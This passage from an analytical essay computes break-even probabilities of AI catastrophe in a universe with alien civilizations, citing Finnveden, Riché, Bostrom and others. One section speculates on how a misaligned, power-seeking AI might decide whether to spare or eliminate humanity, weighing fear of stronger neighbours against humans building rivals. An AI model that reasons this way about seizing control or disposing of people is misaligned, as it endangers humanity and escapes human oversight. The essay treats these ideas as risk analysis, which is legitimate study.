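Considering only Earth's share, an expanding AI is better than extinction if *m* exceeds *fa*. With 64% recovery, the AI's future must be worth more than 64% as much per galaxy as an alien one. Other civilizations would still lose the space, but the total value would be no lower.

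Soares thinks *m* is far below that, because evolution does not shape an AI's aims as it does an alien's. He is about 90% sure that fewer than one in a hundred randomly produced superintelligent AIs would be conscious. Other researchers disagree about whether *m* is positive or negative, as well as about its size. According to Riché, Ryan Greenblatt and Paul Christiano have argued that misaligned AIs might create something good, while Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo have suggested that the result could be worse than nothing.

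Estimates of *m* should be about the AIs that displace humanity, which are likely to have worse values than AIs in general. Finnveden, whom Riché quotes, points out that developers will train AIs not to seize power, so if an AI seizes power anyway, that is evidence that its makers had little control over its values. Takeover is also easier for an AI that is willing to lie, steal and kill. Both points weaken the hopeful argument that developers will train AIs to be kind and that some kindness may survive even if alignment fails.

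### If AIs displaced the aliens too

Naudé argues that any advanced civilization we meet will probably be an AI. He assumes that Earth's history is typical and that AI here will improve itself, come under a single decision-maker and eventually spread through the galaxy. The same should then have happened elsewhere. If those AIs also escaped their makers' control, an AI from Earth would take space only from other AIs like itself, and little of value would be lost.

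But a civilization run by AI may still be pursuing its makers' aims, and a good human expansion might well look the same from outside. The comparison depends on how much alien territory belongs to escaped AIs. If they hold a third of it, and the rest is as good as a human future, Finnveden's recovery fraction makes preventing an expanding AI worth 1.7 times as much as preventing extinction. If they hold nine tenths, the ratio is only 1.07.

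The harm to others therefore gives the least extra reason for concern to people who think AI is almost impossible for anyone to control, and the most to those who think humans are unusually careless and most other species control their AI.

### Fear of the neighbours

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep humanity alive because it would not know what other civilizations exist. A stronger civilization might one day learn how the AI had treated its makers and punish it or refuse to deal with it.

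How much sparing people appeals to an AI depends partly on how it makes decisions. If it considers only the effects of its acts, it will spare people only if it expects that to change how others treat it. If it also considers what its acts are evidence of, it might take its own mercy as evidence that others will welcome it elsewhere, or its own ruthlessness as evidence that it will survive. The case for mercy is strongest for an AI that chooses as if it were deciding for all similar AIs, and that would prefer to live among merciful ones.

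A misaligned AI trying to avoid being destroyed would give up far less by sparing Earth than by leaving galaxies to others. Suppose the AI wants as many resources as possible and assigns probability *r* to someone destroying it because it behaved badly. If good behaviour removes the danger but requires giving up a fraction *x* of its resources, the AI should behave well when *r* is greater than *x*. Leaving humans the Earth and its sunlight takes half a billionth of one star's output, so even a tiny *r* is enough. Leaving others all the space they would have settled means giving up 64% of its territory on Finnveden's average, so *r* would have to be above 64%. Fear of destruction could therefore plausibly save humanity, and perhaps young species on other planets, without returning much of Earth's share of space to anyone.

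Sparing humanity may not work as insurance for the AI. It would take so few of the AI's resources that neighbours would see it as weak evidence of the AI's character. Distant observers might be unable to tell whether people were flourishing or being forced to look happy. If advanced AIs can inspect each other's programs, they would not need such evidence. An AI might also decide that keeping humans alive is dangerous, since they could build a rival to it. People could try to give the AI more reason to fear its neighbours by broadcasting a warning about it to other stars, but a detectable signal would need a great deal of power, and there may be nobody listening.

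Bostrom recommends that humans build an AI that respects the norms of a cosmic host, but this doesn't imply that a misaligned AI would respect them. An AI that wanted to obey these norms out of fear would first have to guess what they were.

Fear could also make an AI more aggressive. Naudé quotes an argument that even a peaceful civilization should settle the space around it before a hostile one can. He also presents a version of the "dark forest" hypothesis, in which civilizations hide and destroy any others they discover. In his game, a civilization that detects another can strike, reply or stay silent. Striking destroys the other side and gives the attacker a positive payoff for removing a possible threat, while every other outcome is worth zero to both. The attacker therefore always strikes, but only because the game leaves out the resources an attack uses, the gains from trade and the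 risk of revealing one's own position (which Naudé mentions). If any of these were large enough, the attacker would do better by leaving the other side alone.

An AI's fears would be most justified if Vinding's quiet expansionists already controlled the region around Earth. They might stop the AI soon after it left the Solar System, in which case it would take little from anyone. But Earth's share would also have been close to zero from the start, and even a good human expansion would have needed the expansionists' permission.

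## How do other civilizations change the break-even probability of catastrophe?

For a civilization alone in the universe, the break-even probability was so close to 1 that a chance to expand seemed worth even near-certain destruction. Neighbours raise the value of staying home, because they would settle some of the space left to them. They also make one kind of catastrophe worse. The published break-even calculations leave aliens out, so the result here is a new calculation from the published estimates of *f* and *a/h*.

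### The formula

Under permanent restraint, the civilization on Earth is worth *e*, and others create *fSa* in the space it leaves. A good expansion is worth *Sh*. If there is a catastrophe, let *q* be the chance that it takes the form of a misaligned AI that spreads from Earth, in which case Earth's share is worth *Sm*. Otherwise humanity dies out without a successor and others still create *fSa*. Going ahead with a probability *p* of catastrophe therefore has an expected value of

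$$(1-p)\,Sh + p\,\big[\,q\,Sm + (1-q)\,fSa\,\big].$$

Setting this equal to $e + fSa$ and solving for *p* gives

$$p^* = \frac{Sh - fSa - e}{Sh - q\,Sm - (1-q)\,fSa}.$$

The numerator is how much better a good expansion is than restraint, and the denominator is how much better a good expansion is than an average catastrophe. The formula works only if the denominator is positive. If it were negative, humanity would on average do more good by failing than by succeeding.

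On a cosmic scale *e* is tiny. Without it, the formula is easier to read as odds. As long as *fa* is greater than *m*,

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{h-fa}{q\,(fa-m)}.$$

Compared with restraint, success gains *h − fa* per unit of space, and an expanding AI loses *fa − m*. Suppose other civilizations would settle 64% of Earth's share and use it as well as humans would, while an AI would do nothing of value with it. If every catastrophe produced such an AI, going ahead would either gain 36% of the value humans would create by settling the whole share or lose 64% of it, so it would be worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe were below 36%.

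### What the estimates imply

Finnveden's average recovery fraction in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* is 64%. Riché uses 84% in *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring*. The table sets *h* to 1 and ignores *e*.

| Assumption | *q* | *f* | *a* | *m* | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else exists | Any | 0 | – | 0 | Nearly 100% |
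| Catastrophes never spread | 0 | 0.64 | 1 | – | Nearly 100% |
| Catastrophes always spread | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0 | 36% |
| The same, with Riché's recovery fraction | 1 | 0.84 | 1 | 0 | 16% |
| Aliens are half as good | 1 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0 | 68% |
| Half of catastrophes spread | 0.5 | 0.64 | 1 | 0 | 53% |
| The AI's future has some value | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.3 | 51% |
| The AI's future is bad | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | −0.5 | 24% |
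| Aliens are worth a ten-thousandth as much | 1 | 0.64 | 0.0001 | 0 | 99.99% |
| Alien settlement is bad | 1 | 0.64 | −0.2 | 0 | Above 100% |

If catastrophes never spread, aliens almost cancel out. Extinction leaves the galaxies to the neighbours, just as restraint does, so the only thing humanity stakes by going ahead is *e*. The formula reduces to

$$p^* = 1-\frac{e}{S(h-fa)}.$$

With 64% recovery and equally good aliens, the break-even probability of catastrophe is about $3\times10^{-18}$ below 1, 2.8 times the gap of $10^{-18}$ in an empty universe. Other civilizations make success less valuable, but it is still worth vastly more than one planet.

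An expanding AI lowers the break-even probability because it takes resources that restraint would have left to other civilizations. If every catastrophe spreads and the AI's future is worthless, the break-even probability is $1-fa$ (with *h* set to 1). With equally good aliens (*a* = 1), Finnveden's wider range for *f*, 30% to 95%, gives break-even probabilities from 70% down to 5%. The break-even probability is higher if only a share *q* of catastrophes would spread. With *f* at 64% and equally good aliens, it is 85% if one catastrophe in ten would spread and 98% if one in a hundred would.

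In the bottom row, going ahead beats restraint even if catastrophe is certain, because even a worthless AI would keep harmful neighbours out. The same is true if *m* is greater than *fa*. Both results are based only on Earth's share and leave out the people the catastrophe would kill.

The size of Earth's share has almost no effect on the break-even probability. *S* multiplies every term except *e*, so a smaller share reduces the gain from success and the harm from an AI by the same factor. For *e* to lower the break-even probability by one percentage point, *Sh* would have to fall to $10^{19}$ lives. At $5\times10^{24}$ lives per galaxy, that is about two millionths of a galaxy. Even in the more crowded of Cook's two example worlds, Earth's descendants get a supercluster.

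The formula also assumes that humanity can maintain its restraint forever. Suppose there is a 50% chance that restraint fails and somebody builds the technology carelessly, with a 90% risk of an expanding AI. Restraint is then worth $0.5\times0.64+0.5\times0.1=0.37$ instead of 0.64, so the break-even probability rises from 36% to 63%.

### Should neighbours make humanity bolder?

Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2022 that evidence of more life in the universe should push people with wide moral concern towards riskier strategies. Riché quotes him in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. Whether he is right depends on *q*. Suppose humanity can choose between a safe plan with a 90% chance of a future worth 1 and an ambitious plan with a 50% chance of a future worth 1.5.

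| What failure means | Safe plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, nobody else exists | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Extinction, others create 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| Expanding AI, others shut out | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Neighbours reduce the loss from extinction because they can settle the space left empty, which makes the ambitious plan better. They can't do this if an AI takes the space before they arrive. Tabarrok's advice therefore suits a gamble that risks, say, an engineered virus, but not one that risks losing control of AI.

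### If aliens run the same risk

So far, *a* has been a fixed number. But if AI is hard for anyone to control, a high risk on Earth also implies a lower *a*, which makes leaving galaxies to others less valuable.

Let $\bar h$ be the average value per unit of space of whatever might spread from Earth, good or bad:

$$\bar h = \frac{(1-p)h + pq\,m}{1-p+pq}.$$

The expected value of going ahead, minus that of restraint, is then

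$$(1-p+pq)\,S\,(\bar h - fa) - e.$$

The first factor is the chance that anything spreads from Earth. If we ignore *e*, going ahead is better whenever what spreads from Earth would, on average, use space better than the neighbours would, counting the space they would leave empty.

If humans are typical, *a* equals $\bar h$, and the bracket becomes $(1-f)\bar h$. This is positive for any *f* below 1, provided the average outcome is good at all. With a worthless AI, going ahead wins by

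$$(1-p)(1-f)\,Sh - e,$$

whatever *q* is. The break-even probability is back to nearly 1. Suppose everyone faces a 90% risk of an expanding AI. Humans who go ahead have a 10% chance of using their share well. If they stay home, others settle 64% of it, but only a tenth of those settlers are any good, so restraint yields 6.4%. Bad odds are no reason to leave space to others who face the same bad odds.

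Restraint has a stronger case if aliens are better than humans at controlling AI. Let *r* be the part of alien territory in the hands of escaped AIs, and suppose the rest is as good as a successful human future. If every catastrophe on Earth spreads,

$$p^* = 1-f(1-r).$$

| Alien territory held by escaped AIs | Break-even with *f* = 0.64 | Break-even with *f* = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 16% |
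| One third | 57% | 44% |
| One half | 68% | 58% |
| Nine tenths | 94% | 92% |

Someone who accepts the second row and puts the risk on Earth at 70% should prefer restraint. Someone who puts the risk at 70% both on Earth and for other civilizations should go ahead, because the break-even probability is then at least 75%. The decision depends on how the two risks compare, so a high estimate of the risk on Earth does not settle it.

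The symmetry result is fragile, however. Suppose a person gives probability *c* to the view that aliens face exactly the risk humans do, and otherwise expects them to keep perfect control. With *q* = 1,

$$p^* = \frac{1-f}{1-cf}.$$

At *c* = 90%, the break-even probability is 85% with Finnveden's recovery fraction and 66% with Riché's. A small doubt has such a large effect because the two possibilities have very different stakes when risk is high. The choice hardly matters if everyone is likely to fail, since little value is available anywhere, but if only humans are likely to fail, going ahead could ruin galaxies that others would have used well.

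Riché builds the symmetry into his model. He assigns 1 to a future in which an aligned civilization spreads from Earth, 0 to one in which a misaligned AI does, and a constant *C* to one in which nothing does. He sets *C* at 75% of the expected value of whatever might spread from Earth, so a future in which something spreads is always better on average than one in which nothing does. Even in his pessimistic scenario, where humanity has only a 1% chance of a good outcome and half of the failures spread, going ahead has the higher expected value.

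His scenarios can also give a break-even probability if one holds *C* fixed and solves for the risk at which going ahead and restraint are equally good.

| Riché's scenario | Assumed probability of failure | Value of others' settlement (*C*) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 50% | 0.50 | 67% |
| Pessimistic | 99% | 0.015 | 99.3% |

In both rows the break-even probability lies above the assumed risk, as it must when *C* is set that way. Riché does not insist on the assumption. He guesses, speculatively, that other civilizations create 95% to 99% as much value per unit of resources as whatever spreads from Earth, with a 50% interval of 0.90 to 1.05 and an 80% interval of 0.25 to 2. With 84% recovery, restraint is better if the ratio exceeds 1.19. That threshold is outside his 50% interval but well inside his 80% interval, so either choice could be better. He also notes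 that people who think humanity is unusually bad at AI safety or has unusually worrying values might put the overall ratio, recovery included, above 1, in which case they should prefer restraint.

### Averaging over empty and crowded universes

Nobody knows how crowded the universe is, so a decision has to average over several possibilities. The right average of *f* gives each possible universe a weight equal to its probability times the size of Earth's share there:

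$$\bar f = \frac{\mathrm{E}[Sf]}{\mathrm{E}[S]}.$$

Suppose there are even odds of an empty universe, where Earth gets everything within reach (*S* = 1, *f* = 0), and a crowded one, where Earth gets a twentieth and others would recover nearly all of it (*S* = 0.05, *f* = 0.95). If aliens are as good as humans and every catastrophe spreads, a good expansion is worth 0.525 on average and restraint is worth 0.024. The weighted *f* is the ratio of the two, about 0.045, so the break-even probability is 95.5%. The plain average of *f*, 0.475, would give 52.5%, which is too low because it gives the crowded universe half the weight when that universe accounts for less than a twentieth of the expected space at stake.

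*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* reproduces an exchange between William MacAskill and Toby Ord that shows how strongly the break-even probability depends on whether aliens would settle the same systems. MacAskill gave a 90% chance that they would, with similar value. Treating that as *f* = 0.9 gives a break-even probability of 10% for an expanding AI. Ord replied that he thinks humanity is more likely alone in the part of the universe it can affect, though he called the alternative quite plausible. If "more likely" means 60%, and the other 40% goes to the crowded universe described above, the weighted *f* is 0.03 and the break-even probability is 97%. In the discussion of Finnveden's post, a reader who had worked on similar questions with Bostrom wrote that even for a total utilitarian who accepts Finnveden's approach to anthropics, much or most of the expected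 value might come from scenarios with little overlap with aliens.

Counting one's copies pushes the other way, because a crowded universe contains more of them. The weight on each universe is then its probability, times the space at stake for each copy, times the number of copies. In the even-odds example:

| Copies in the crowded universe for each one in the empty universe | Weighted *f* | Break-even probability |
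|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 95.5% |
| 20 | 0.475 | 52.5% |
| 100 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 7% |

If a civilization's share is one-twentieth the size, having twenty times as many copies exactly makes up for it. With more copies than that, the crowded universe dominates. The self-indication assumption has the same effect for someone who does not think of herself as choosing for copies, because it makes the crowded universe more probable by the same factor.

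Finnveden's 64% and Riché's 84% already include both weights, so applying either again would count it twice. For people who reject both the self-indication assumption and responsibility for copies, Riché's upper limits on recovery were about 1% on Finnveden's distribution and 50% on Cook's. The break-even probability is then above 99% or 50%, respectively, and weighting by the space at stake would raise it further. A dispute about anthropics can therefore move the break-even probability from below one in five to nearly 100%, even among people who agree about astronomy and ethics.

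Choosing for the neighbours as well as for one's exact copies raises the break-even probability, because neighbours who also stay home cannot settle the galaxies Earth leaves empty. With neighbours scattered at random and an average of three within reach of any place, the break-even probability is 16% if all of them expand regardless of what Earth does, 36% if half of them stay home whenever Earth does, and 81% if nine in ten do. If every civilization followed the same policy, universal restraint would leave all the galaxies empty, and the break-even probability would return to its value in a universe with no other civilizations.

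### Extra weight on harm

Someone who thinks taking value from others is worse than failing to create it can count the loss *k* times. The two natural ways to do this give different results.

She might apply the weight whenever anything from Earth occupies space that others would have used, whether that is a flourishing human civilization or an AI. If every catastrophe spreads and the AI's future is worthless, the break-even probability becomes

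$$p^* = 1-k f\,\frac{a}{h}.$$

Alternatively, she might think that people have as good a claim to unclaimed galaxies as anyone else, but that letting an AI loose on the neighbours is a wrong. She then applies the weight only to the catastrophe:

$$p^* = \frac{h-fa}{h-fa+kfa}.$$

With 64% recovery and aliens half as good as humans, the results are:

| Weight on harm (*k*) | Applied to all expansion | Applied only to an expanding AI |
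|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 36% | 52% |
| 3 | 4% | 41% |
| 10 | Never go ahead | 18% |

On the first view, a large enough weight rules out even a perfectly safe expansion, but on the second, a safe expansion is always permissible and the weight only lowers the risk one may take to achieve it.

A weight on all expansion also overturns the symmetry result. If humans and aliens face the same risk, the gain from going ahead is proportional to $1-kf$, so whatever the size of the risk, going ahead is better if *k* is below $1/f$ and restraint is better if *k* is above it. The threshold $1/f$ is 1.56 with Finnveden's recovery fraction and 1.19 with Riché's. Many people who think harming is worse than failing to help would choose a *k* above both.

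These weights have little effect if others have little of value to lose. For example, someone who expects alien galaxies to be worth a ten-thousandth as much as human ones could set *k* to 10 and still have a break-even probability above 99.9%.

### Published calculations without aliens

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a break-even probability on very different grounds. He compares never building superintelligence with building it at once, and counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without it. If it goes well, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Building it raises life expectancy as long as

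$$(1-p)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which means that *p* must be below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal.

This has the same form as the empty-universe formula, with years of life in place of settled galaxies. Bostrom sets aside aliens, anthropics and unusual decision theories as "arcane", though he considers them relevant, and leaves the interests of possible future people for later work. Adding aliens would not change his 97%, because nobody alive today loses anything if an AI keeps a distant civilization from reaching a galaxy a billion years from now. Aliens affect the calculation only for someone who also cares about them or about the distant future.

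Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious conclusion about AI that can do all economically valuable work. They model a planner who maximizes human welfare over time and has a realistic aversion to risk. If the planner cannot eliminate the risk of extinction, not building such AI may be the best choice. The result reverses only if a person's wellbeing at any moment can rise without limit as the economy grows. Otherwise, even immense wealth improves life by a limited amount, while extinction ends it entirely. For example, if success made human life at most 5% better than it would be without such AI, the break-even probability would be about 5%.

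The contrast with Bostrom's 97% comes mainly from how much success can add. Bostrom lets success multiply the length of life by 35, while Growiec and Prettner stress that extra consumption brings diminishing benefits. Neither calculation counts any value from filling galaxies with new people. In the formula with aliens, the low figures arise because other civilizations would otherwise have used the space. This reason for caution is independent of the one about diminishing benefits.

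Diminishing returns can make aliens nearly irrelevant to the break-even probability. Finnveden notes that his comparison assumes value is proportional to resources. Suppose instead that the value of each civilization's future rises with the logarithm of its number of lives, so that staying on Earth is worth 17 and a good expansion 35. If one large neighbour would double its territory by taking the space Earth leaves, its future gains only 0.3, and the break-even probability falls from 51.4% without the neighbour to 50.6% with it. On this view, taking territory from a civilization that already has plenty does little harm, but preventing a civilization from arising would be a loss as large as humanity's own future. Settlers would therefore have strong reason to leave young planets some room.

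### Going ahead now or later

A risk below the break-even probability makes going ahead better than *permanent* restraint, but waiting may be better than either. Suppose the risk is 30% today and the break-even probability is 36%. Going ahead now is worth 0.70, against 0.64 for staying home for good. If a thousand years of safety work would cut the risk to 10%, with a 1% chance that humanity dies out from some other cause in the meantime, waiting is worth

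$$0.99\times0.90+0.01\times0.64 = 0.90.$$

Bostrom summarizes several earlier models of this kind of choice. Binder (2021) weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk of dying out while waiting, and finds that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. Jones (2024) asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value.

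Aliens would lengthen the wait in Binder's model. Let π be the chance of success if humanity goes ahead now, π′ the yearly improvement in that chance, and δ the yearly background risk of extinction without a successor. In an empty universe, waiting another year is worthwhile while π′ is greater than δπ. If others would create *fa* in the space after an extinction, and an AI catastrophe would shut them out, the condition becomes (with *h* set to 1)

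$$\pi' > \delta\,(\pi - fa).$$

Suppose the chance of success is 80% and the background risk is 0.1% a year. In an empty universe, humanity should keep waiting only while safety work adds at least 0.08 percentage points a year to its chance of success. With *fa* at 0.64, 0.016 points a year is enough, because dying out while waiting loses much less. If the chance of success is below 64%, the required improvement is negative, so humanity should wait even if safety work is making no progress.

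Bostrom's own timing results favour much shorter delays, typically less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. This is because he counts the interests of people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and anyone who dies before superintelligence arrives misses the centuries of life it might bring.
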